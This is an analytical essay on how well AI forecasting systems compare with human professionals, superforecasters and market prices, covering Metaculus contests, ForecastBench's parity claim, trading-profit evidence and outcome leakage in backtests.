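The estimate also assumes that the questions are independent. Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions in the bot-only part of the tournament, but weights every Pro question equally. If several of the 99 depended on the same event, the true interval is wider than the published one.

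The bots could cover much of the distance to the supposed ceiling on forecasting without any single round showing it clearly. Suppose the Pros say 50% on a set of questions, and an AI at the level of Alexander's first anchor correctly splits them into 64% and 36%. The AI would lead by about four points a question, and probably by less on questions where the answer is more obvious. A round with the spring's variability has about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The results fit Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, since the bots haven't outperformed the human team, but the results would look much the same if the bots were about to overtake it.

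The spring interval was less than half as wide as the one from mid-2025, with almost the same number of questions. It was narrower because the gap between the two teams' scores varied much less from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 18 points compared with about 42. Most likely, the teams' forecasts had become more similar, which leaves the better team less chance to show its skill.

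### Individual Pros and individual bots

The Pros still look better when forecasters are ranked individually. In spring they took nine of the top ten places on the shared questions, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth Pro. In summer, according to Wilson, the Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Luck affects a ranking of many individuals more than a comparison of two teams, and the average scores of the best bots and most of the Pros were within each other's margins of error. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had a higher average than six of the ten Pros but came 15th because the ranking uses total points and it answered only 71 questions.

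Nine of ten Pros beat every bot, but the Pro and bot teams nearly tied because the bots gained more from being pooled. The bot that had done best on the other questions scored −4.51 alone against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Each Pro could see what the other nine thought before settling on a forecast, so the Pros probably had much of the benefit of pooling before Metaculus took the median. The bots worked separately, which left more errors for the median to cancel.

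Adding bots to a team helps only if they forecast well. Teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten in both 2026 rounds, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A developer who reports that the "AI crowd" has matched or failed to match the Pros should therefore say which bots it included.

In spring, the bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice ones but led by 3.47 on numerical ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into these differences because the samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. Bots may also have an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill on numerical questions, because they submit a probability distribution as a list of numbers while people draw it on a screen. Some developers used this to put all their probability on whole numbers when the answer had to be one, such as a count of aircraft deliveries.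 Metaculus reclassifies such questions when it notices the problem.

The yes-or-no questions are the most relevant to the claim that bots forecast events as well as the best people do. On those questions, the Pros' lead was twice their overall lead, but chance could still easily explain it.

### Calibration in the contests

The head-to-head score combines calibration and resolution, so it can't show which team was better calibrated. In one of the early rounds, Metaculus compared the two teams' calibration directly. The top bot team was worse than the Pros at both calibration and discrimination, which is closely related to resolution.

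The bots' forecasts were also inconsistent with one another. Some questions came in sets of three, in which event A would happen if and only if B or C did, and B and C couldn't both happen. The probabilities of B and C should then add up to the probability of A. The Pros' median forecasts for B and C added up to 1.02 times their forecast for A, and the bot team's added up to 1.24 times. If the bots gave A 50%, for example, they would give B and C a total of 62%. Those three forecasts can't all be calibrated. Even if the 50% is right, the total for B and C is about a quarter too high.

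According to Metaculus, most winning bots now average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap it at a minimum and a maximum. This should remove most large calibration errors on ordinary questions. But a bot with a 2% minimum can't be calibrated for events that happen one time in a thousand. It probably does well in the tournament anyway, since such a rare event is unlikely to happen during a four-month season.

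The near-ties in 2026 are weak evidence about whether the bots have caught up on calibration. A team that says 55% whenever the right probability is 50% loses 0.5 points a question, and one that says 15% when the right probability is 10% loses 1.1 points. A team could make errors of this size on every question and still have a total score of about zero if its resolution were slightly better.

The bots and the professionals shared too few questions for a calibration curve to show reliably which group was better calibrated. Only 63 of the 99 were yes-or-no questions, so with ten bins, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated team an expected calibration error of around 12 points. Combining several rounds would add questions, but the bots in the first round are very different systems from those in the latest.

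One result from spring suggests that the teams differed in confidence. The Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, which would happen by luck only about one time in a hundred if each team were equally likely to win each question. But the bots' wins were often larger, so the average scores were nearly equal. This would happen if the Pros were usually more confident. Suppose the Pros give 5% to each of 100 unlikely events, the bots give 8%, and seven happen. The Pros win by about three points on each of the 93 events that don't happen, but the bots win by 47 points on each of the other seven and finish slightly ahead overall. The bots are also better calibrated in this example. The actual result could have other explanations, such as the Pros missing a few important pieces of news.

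### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is better known than FutureEval, and anyone can enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup; de Neufville works with Preseen. In the summer Cup, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing the Cup and ForecastBench, a separate test covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

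The Cup is good evidence that the best bots beat most of the people who enter. With hundreds of entrants, three bots are unlikely to have finished in the top five by luck. It is much weaker evidence that bots beat the best people because, as the Hindustan Times points out, the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

The number of entrants also makes the field look stronger than it is, because most of them answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, placing it in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and among them the bot also ranked 33rd, in the bottom half. A bot can easily answer every question, which is a large advantage when the ranking depends on total points.

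The top rankings are also unreliable with only about 50 questions. In the spring FutureEval round, each Pro's average score over 99 questions was uncertain by about seven points either way, which would rise to about ten points over 50 questions. The best and worst of the ten Pros were less than seven points apart, so a contest as long as the Cup would often put them in the wrong order. When hundreds of people and bots enter, the winner probably benefited from luck as well as skill.

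The summer standings show how much rankings can change. On 20 August, about two weeks before the end, de Neufville recorded bots in first, fourth and fifth place, with a bot called laertes in the lead. By the end, bots held the top two places and the best human was third. That bot had been part of the spring FutureEval team but wasn't among the top 20 individuals on the questions shared with the Pros.

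Jeffrey Liang, who built the eventual winner, told the newspaper that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The startups' expensive data and methods may add little, but with so few questions, a good bot could also beat a slightly better one by chance. De Neufville, whose own company did well in the Cup, calls such results "exhibition results" and doesn't think they prove that AI agents are as good as human forecasters.

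A bot can win the Cup even if bots are no better than the Pros, partly because the Cup and FutureEval reward different things. FutureEval scores the forecast in place when a question closes, after the Pros have had three days to consider it. In the Cup, forecasters earn the most points by staying close to the truth the longest, so they have to keep updating. Preseen's bot, for example, monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans and read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A person could do this too, but few would every day for every question. Such a bot might win through persistence, with judgment no better than a Pro's. This is the advantage of scale described in the first section, and it is useful to anyone who needs current forecasts.

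The other difference is that the Cup ranks individuals, while FutureEval compares bots with the median forecast of ten selected professionals, which is harder to beat than most single entrants. It is therefore not surprising that the best bots can win an open contest and still trail a professional team by a point or so.

The fall Cup should provide another result soon. Metaculus (2026) scheduled it for 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, so it had no final ranking when the summer FutureEval results came out in December. If a bot finishes first again, luck will be a less convincing explanation, especially if it is the same bot.

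### AI on the human side

Neither contest is purely between people and machines. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's system like another professional forecaster. The Pros in FutureEval may well use AI too. Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots, but the Pros can still ask an AI for its opinion.

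If the Pros use AI, the near-tie is between bots and people who use AI, and bots might be well ahead of people working alone. AI use might also help explain why the two teams' forecasts have become so similar. The human score would also depend on how good the available AI tools are. As the models improve, the Pros could improve with them, and the gap could stay near zero for years while both sides got much better. To see how bots compare with people working without AI, Metaculus could add a third team, made up of Pros who agree not to use it, and give all three teams the same questions.

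## ForecastBench and the comparison with market prices

The Metaculus contests give people and bots the same questions, but only about 100 at a time. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses many more questions but compares people and AI systems less directly. The AI systems answer 500 new questions every two weeks, while the superforecasters they are compared with made forecasts only once, in July 2024. In July 2026, the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters.

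### How the benchmark works

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the current design. Half of each round's questions are "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. (Metaculus isn't a market, but the institute uses the word for any crowd forecast.) Software generates the other half, "dataset questions", from public data series and fixed templates. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its recent average.

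Karger, Bastani and colleagues explain in *ForecastBench* (2025) that forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years away. The institute assembles the questions ten days before forecasts are due and includes that day's market price with each market question.

The tournament leaderboard allows any tools and gives every system the market prices. The baseline leaderboard tests models without prices or other help. A new entry appears on either leaderboard only after 50 days, but a preliminary leaderboard ranks it on dataset questions after about ten days.

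### Adjusting for difficulty

Comparing raw Brier scores would be misleading because the people and the AI systems answered different questions. For market questions, the institute therefore subtracts the market's Brier score on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's score. Suppose a superforecaster gives 80% to an event that the market puts at 60%, an AI system gives 97% to a different event that the market puts at 98%, and both events happen. The AI has the better raw score because lower is better, and it scored 0.0009 against the superforecaster's 0.04. But the market's scores were 0.16 on the first question and 0.0004 on the second, so the superforecaster's adjusted score is −0.12, which is better than the market, and the AI's is +0.0005, which is slightly worse.

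Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from forecasters' scores. Suppose the systems that entered two successive rounds averaged 0.10 in the first and 0.15 in the second. The institute would treat the second round as 0.05 harder and credit a newcomer to that round with the difference. A chain of such comparisons connects today's systems to the superforecasters of 2024. If the older systems did worse only because their knowledge was out of date, the newcomer gets undeserved credit. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark, the institute limits this problem by dropping models from the estimate a year after their training data ends.

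The institute then converts the adjusted scores to a scale from 0 to 100:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

In March 2026, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.086. The square root is 0.293, so their index, 100 × (1 − 0.293), was about 70.7. The best AI systems had a score of 0.103 and an index of 67.9. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, warns that an index of 70 doesn't mean 70% of the answers were right. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of 51.

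Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was a proper score, then withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question with a 70% chance of a yes, a forecaster who honestly says 70% has an expected index of 58, while one who says 100% has an expected index of 70. The incentive to exaggerate almost disappears with ten or more independent questions. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting the average to the index.

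### The claim of parity

Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters' median forecast was well ahead of the best AI system of the time (p < 0.001). By October 2025 the gap had narrowed to 0.02 Brier points, and Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would close it in November 2026. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues moved the projected date to May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

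The Forecasting Research Institute announced on 16 July 2026 that AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives a final probability. A test for a difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.15 and 0.16, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. As with the near-ties on Metaculus, these results can't show that the AI systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

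Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute said no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting because many involve one-off events, where looking up data helps less. On the preliminary board, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, but they aren't all independent, since the top three came from one developer, Torchcast.

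The institute listed several caveats. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical link to them becomes less reliable over time. Scores could change as more questions settled. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The human record is also smaller than the number of forecasts suggests. Dominus counts 57 settled market questions and 521 settled dataset forecasts for the superforecasters, and each set makes up half of their overall score. The dataset forecasts come from only about 110 questions, most of them scored at several dates, so many of the outcomes are closely related.

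### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* about a week later. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It objected mainly that the institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with a "frozen" human baseline from 2024. The superforecasters' questions also dated from 2024, so they did not have to predict 2026 with two-year-old news. But the comparison depends heavily on the difficulty adjustment, and it can't show how well superforecasters would do today, with better tools.

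Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, reports an average of about eight forecasters per question, whereas even the company's most basic commissions use teams of at least 16. This is a strong objection to any claim that AI has matched the best human aggregate, but a weaker one to the Forecasting Research Institute's claim, which concerned the median of these particular forecasts. A reader of the institute's October post made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the model. Cassi's system avoids some of that disadvantage by combining several models.

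Good Judgment argued that some of the market questions were really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Developers also know the templates for the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024, and can design systems specifically for them. The preliminary board, which has only dataset questions, can be unstable. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March 2026, but three had fallen behind by mid-April. Good Judgment also reported that one superforecaster in an earlier survey expected a system to pass the human mark by chance eventually, because so many enter.

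The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In a new round, people and current AI systems would answer the same questions, so the comparison would no longer depend on two years of difficulty estimates. The round would not satisfy Good Judgment if the superforecasters again worked alone and forecast only once.

### The copier line

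A system can do well on market questions by copying the price it is given. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best AI score on these questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and that its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

In August 2026, Dominus calculated the score a system would get by always copying the market price on the day forecasts are due. The institute subtracts that price's Brier score from the system's, so the adjusted score would be zero. To convert this to the Brier Index, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August. That gives an index of 72.3.

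The price in the question, however, is ten days older and slightly less accurate. On 3,175 settled questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, a difference of 0.0076. A system that copies the price it was given should therefore score

(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 = 70.93

Dominus calls this the copier line.

| Forecasts on market questions | Adjusted Brier score (lower is better) | Brier Index, August 2026 |
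|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Market price given in the question | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| The institute's own AI runs, with the price | about +0.025 | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | about +0.158 | 51.5 |

(The adjusted scores in the last two rows follow from the index.)

The last two rows come from runs in which the institute gave its own models the same questions with and without the market price. The models did barely better than answering 50% every time when they didn't see the price. Seeing it improved their scores by about 16 points, but they still scored below the copier line, so repeating the price unchanged would have scored better. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored at or below that line.

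Dominus also tested whether luck could explain the differences, using the 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions. Dominus drew 2,000 new samples from each entry's questions to see how much its average score varied. After a correction for running 527 tests at once, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the newer price from the due date. An entry that copied the older price exactly would score 0.0076 worse than the newer one on average and, with enough questions, would count as significantly worse. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the older price or even improved on it slightly. The entries also go back through 33 rounds, so many probably come from older models, and the total is weak evidence about the best current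 ones.

Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Without the correction, their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017. About 90 entries weren't clearly worse than the market, and if none of those had a real advantage, about two would still look clearly better by luck. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark before anyone knew their scores, but much less so for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system for its high score on market questions, and many of those questions were probably also in Dominus's test.

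The ranking between the two is very weak evidence that Cassi is better. Cassi's adjusted score is better by 0.0047, but each score is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.017. If the two were equally good, Cassi would still lead by 0.0047 or more about a third of the time by chance.

The analysis also shows why old and new index values shouldn't be compared. In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, and that the AI's Brier score was about 50% worse. By August the superforecasters' index had dropped to 75.6, though their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. The average market question had become harder, so the institute was adding a larger number back to the adjusted scores. With the August number, the same AI's Brier score would have been about 33% worse. In April, that AI was also slightly below the 76.3 that anyone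 would have scored by submitting the due-date price.

All of this comes from one pseudonymous forum post, but Dominus published the code and used public data, so others can check it. The institute confirmed to Dominus its reason for scoring market questions against the due-date price. Dominus doesn't dispute the institute's claim of parity, and the two results are compatible because an AI system can be about as accurate as the superforecasters even if there is little evidence that either beats the market.

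### What a forecaster adds to the price

A system that scores about the same as one copying market prices hasn't necessarily copied them. A system that had never seen a price but was exactly as accurate as the market would get about the same score, and that would be impressive. Forecasts close to the market price don't prove copying either. Several leading entries were within half a percentage point of the market price on more than 40% of their forecasts, and one was that close on 67%. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where any competent forecaster would be close to the market. The superforecasters also had the prices, and at least one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

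A score above the line is evidence that the system had information the price didn't contain, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would do where there is no market. To test that, developers would have to withhold the price, as on the baseline board. This is getting harder to enforce because, as Bastani and colleagues point out, a system with search tools can look prices up.

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, according to Good Judgment's summary. The AI did about as well as the market, but its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better, and cites September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% probability while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that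 they forecast better than the market. On the log score, they gained about eight points over a market at 92%, and their loss would have been infinite if the Fed had not cut.

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still improve the market's forecast. Suppose the market's squared distance from the best possible forecast averages 0.010, an AI's averages 0.030, and their errors are independent. A combined forecast that gives the market three-quarters of the weight and the AI one-quarter has an average squared distance of 0.0075, a quarter less than the market's.

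*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether executives will say a particular word during an earnings call, and found that combining the market price with a language model's estimate gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone. The model was also better calibrated when instructed to evaluate the price as a starting point, particularly where the price implied an uncertain outcome. The experiment used historical data from one unusual type of market, so the results may not apply to forecasts of elections or wars.

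Some scoring methods can't detect an advantage over the market. Karger and colleagues describe how ForecastBench's original design scored unsettled market questions by the distance between the forecast and the latest crowd forecast. A system that correctly disagreed with the crowd would lose points until the question settled or the crowd moved to its view. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) likewise treats market prices as the best approximation of the true probabilities where it doesn't use outcomes, a standard under which the ideal forecaster would simply copy the market.

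### Calibration against market prices

Market prices are not perfectly calibrated either. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that their calibration differs between topics and warns that pooling topics can hide this. In political markets on Kalshi, larger trades were associated with more compressed prices, meaning prices too close to 50%. The paper also notes that a price need not equal the traders' average belief, because traders differ in their preferences.

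An AI system could exploit such a bias without any information about individual events. If contracts priced at 70 cents in some category pay out 76% of the time, a bot that buys all of them would profit on average. Its forecasts would be better calibrated than the market's but have no more resolution. A claim that a bot beats market prices should therefore include a comparison with recalibrated prices, for the reason FutureSearch gave about crowds.

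Earlier language models were far from having this advantage. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions, and most did worse than the base rate. The study predates the systems that came close to parity in 2026, so its findings may not apply to them.

Prophet Arena is another benchmark that uses live prediction-market events, and it compares models by Brier score. AI Prophet's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* notes that its simplified description of the scoring assumes only one listed outcome can happen. That assumption fails for a pair of markets on whether Bitcoin will be above $100,000 and whether it will be above $100,500, since both can happen. The two markets will nearly always settle the same way. Exchanges list many series of contracts like these, so a long record of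 market questions may contain few independent tests.

### Trading profit as evidence

A trader with better probabilities than the market can make money from the difference. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the right probability is 46%. Each contract then earns six cents on average, or 15% of its cost. Anyone whose forecast is above 40% has a reason to buy.

At a fixed stake, this is a poor test of calibration. A trader who thinks the probability is 90% buys the same contract and earns the same average profit, though her forecast is 44 points too high. Her error matters if she bets more when she is more confident. The Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth, stakes this fraction of a trader's money on a contract with price c and forecast p:

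stake = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The trader who says 46% stakes 10% of her money on each bet, and her money grows by about 0.7% per bet in the long run. The trader who says 90% stakes 83% and typically loses 45% of her money per bet, so she is soon ruined.

Under this rule, and without fees, a trader's money is multiplied by p/c if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − c) if it doesn't. The trader's head-to-head score against the market price is 100 times the logarithm of that multiplier. In this ideal case, profit measures accuracy in the same way as Metaculus's contests do.

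The largest reported profit belongs to a developer of Preseen's AI forecaster. According to the Hindustan Times, he turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the platform's history. A founder presumably reported the same profit to Astral Codex Ten, but credited his AI. The newspaper credited the developer and didn't describe the AI's part in the trades.

Growth on that scale corresponds to a total lead over the market of about 1,090 points, or only about 1.1 points a bet over 1,000 successive Kelly bets. The Pros had a similar lead over the bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 round. A bot could gain roughly that much per bet by sorting the market's 50-cent contracts into those with a 57% chance and those with a 43% chance.

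Luck could also explain the profit. A trader with no advantage who starts with $35 and makes only fair bets has at most a one in 55,000 chance of ever reaching $1.94 million. If half a million people tried, as many as nine might succeed, and newspapers would report on those nine. If only a few hundred bot developers tried, luck would be unlikely to explain it. The size of the profit, if accurate, is therefore fairly good evidence of some advantage, but it doesn't show what the advantage was.

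FutureSearch's reported result is more modest. The Hindustan Times says its Kalshi portfolio grew by 6% from an initial $100,000 between June and September. That percentage means little without the number and size of the bets. With 100 independent even-money bets of $1,000 each, a forecaster with no skill would make at least $6,000 about 31% of the time. With 1,000 such bets of $100 each, the chance would be about 3%. Astral Codex Ten also reported a founder's claim that his company was beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The blogger believed the claim but acknowledged that the results could be luck.

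Trading costs can make a good forecaster look bad. If a trader with a six-cent advantage pays two cents in fees and another two because the buying price is above the latest price, she keeps only two cents. With the same costs, a trader with a three-cent advantage loses one cent, even though her forecasts are better than the market's.

Prices in small markets may reflect the views of only a few people, so they are easier to beat than a large crowd's, but a trader can't stake much before the price moves. The developer's Kelly stakes on those 57% contracts would have been 14% of his money, or about $5 at the start and $140,000 after he had made his first million. Few small markets could absorb $140,000, so he probably didn't earn the same return on every bet.

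Speed is perhaps the trading advantage that is hardest to distinguish from foresight. If a bot reads a court ruling ten seconds before other traders and buys at the old price, it profits from an event that has already happened. ForecastBench gave its superforecasters ten days to forecast, and it awards no points for being a few seconds early.

Trading profits also depend on trading skill. *The Losing Winner*, a 2025 workshop paper by Jang, Kim and Zhang, describes in its subtitle an AI agent "that predicts the market but loses money". *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed prediction-market trades with the same forecaster, changing only the rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk. The results improved materially, although the sample was modest and the paper calls its findings preliminary. *Prediction Arena* (2026) has AI models trade real money on live markets and describes this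 as a cleaner measure of predictive ability than tests on past data. Live trading prevents models from already knowing the outcomes, but the final balance also depends on how well they manage a portfolio and time their trades.

Forecasting companies could provide better evidence by publishing every forecast, including those they didn't trade on, with its time and the market price at that moment. Analysts could then score the forecasts against the prices without adjusting for fees or stakes. If a bot can correctly sort 50-cent contracts into those with a 57% chance of paying out and those with a 43% chance, about 400 independent forecasts would usually be enough to show that its forecasts contain information that the market prices don't.

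## Tests on past questions, recalibration and training

It can take months for 400 live forecasts to settle, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the system that made them. Most developers therefore rely on backtests. They pick a past date, restrict the system to what people knew by then, and ask it about later events whose outcomes they can already look up. This lets them score a thousand forecasts in an afternoon. The score measures forecasting ability only if the system can't find out what happened, which developers have found very hard to ensure.

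### How outcomes leak into a backtest

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer reports as the end of its training text. Paleka and colleagues point out that a backtest on later events may still be unsafe, because developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, not to guarantee that the training text contains nothing later. They asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden met Xi Jinping that year, and it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Using only events after a model's release is safer, but it leaves very few settled questions for testing the newest models.

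To test models on questions whose answers they may already know, some researchers tell them to ignore what they learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments, 201 of which had settled before every model's cutoff and 276 after. They told the models to use only information from before 1 January 2023. The two groups were about equally hard for people, with the Metaculus crowd's early forecasts scoring 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The models did much better on the older questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for geopolitics, perhaps because wars and elections get much more coverage.

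One model, asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, answered 100% and cited ratifications that happened after the cutoff date it was given. Most leaks of later information are harder to spot. An automated check found no such information in over 98% of the models' written reasoning, yet knowledge of later events still improved their scores. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, showed fewer leaks in their explanations but still gained a larger advantage from later information, 0.086 Brier points compared with 0.064 for the other models.

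The clearest evidence that memory was responsible comes from two models with different training cutoffs. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204 on the same questions. GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions whose answers neither model could have known.

Search engines are another source of leaks. A forecasting system needs recent news, so in a backtest the developer usually gives it a search tool that returns only pages from before the chosen date. But publishers often update a page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated January to September 2024. They got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize, which the committee announced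 in October.

Even correctly dated pages can leak information about later events, because a modern search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently shows the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Filtering out pages that mention later events can't fix this. Developers could save copies of the web over time and search them with simple word matching, but they would probably find less useful information.

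The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, which she would have reached in 2026. A backtest run in 2025 can include this question only because the answer is no, since a yes could not have been confirmed yet. A system that detects it is in a backtest can therefore infer the answer without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one published question set and 10% of another had this flaw. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

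Some developers have software write questions from old news articles, but news articles mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Even simple classifiers were right on more than 80% of the questions in the set that included this one.

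A backtest with no leaks can still reward gambling. Suppose that in September 2024 a system forecasts a set of political events that each have a 90% chance if one candidate wins the presidency and a 10% chance if the other does. The race is even, so a system that accounts for both outcomes forecasts 50% and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A system that assumes the first candidate will win forecasts 90%. Its expected score is 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 if the other does, for a worse average of 0.41. But if a developer tests many versions, the best score will probably come from one that guessed the winner. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that no single event affects them all.

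### FiveThirtyNine

FiveThirtyNine, the bot that the Center for AI Safety called superhuman in September 2024, now belongs to the history of the field, but it shows how several of these problems can combine. Phan and colleagues built it on GPT-4o and backtested it on 177 Metaculus questions. They reported an accuracy of 87.7%, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. That difference is worth little more than one question, and accuracy is not a strictly proper score. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, gives the Brier scores:

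| Forecast | Brier score on the 177 questions |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine after recalibration | 0.0934 |

The bot did worse than the crowd until its makers recalibrated its forecasts. They didn't recalibrate the crowd's forecasts, and FutureSearch objected to this. The same correction might well have helped the crowd, because pooled human forecasts tend to be too cautious.

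The test also relied on GPT-4o's official cutoff and on date-restricted search. GPT-4o's training data turned out to include Mike Johnson's election as Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, which was the subject of a Metaculus question. One reader searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", the example Phan and colleagues had used to explain their method, with the dates limited to before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. It isn't known whether the bot retrieved pages like this, but a few leaked answers would be enough to produce its lead over the crowd, which was only 0.0018.

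Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of AI forecasting, then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the bot improved on that baseline by only about half as much as the crowd did. Halawi published this informal check in a social media thread, not a reviewed paper. Still, the crowd's lead was 30 times the lead that Phan and colleagues had claimed for the bot.

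### The AIA Forecaster

The hedge fund Bridgewater made a similar claim in November 2025, with much better evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs ten separate agents on each question. Each agent searches the news, decides what to look up next, and gives a probability. A supervising model then identifies where the agents disagree and runs more searches to resolve the differences. Finally, a formula recalibrates the result.

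On questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.15), and Alur and colleagues claim only that the two are indistinguishable. Without recalibration, the system scored between 0.1125 and 0.1140, depending on how it combined the ten forecasts, slightly worse than the superforecasters. The researchers also applied the same recalibration formula to the superforecasters' forecasts, a check that FiveThirtyNine's makers had skipped. The system stayed ahead even with the setting that suited the superforecasters best.

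They also audited their search results for leaks. One search with a cutoff in July 2024 had returned a company's share price from July 2025, because the page contained a live price display. The researchers used a language model to flag results like this and checked 502 of its classifications by hand. In that sample, it had flagged 16 of the 25 real leaks and wrongly flagged 65 other results. From these figures, they estimated that 1.65% of all search results contained leaks.

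Even a leak rate of 1.65% per search result can affect many questions. If each forecast draws on 20 results and leaks are spread evenly, 28% of forecasts will have at least one. The true figure may be lower, because leaks probably cluster on certain pages, such as those with share prices. The system's lead over about 500 questions adds up to only 1.7 Brier points, so leaks could account for all of it if they turned about 16 ordinary forecasts into perfect ones.

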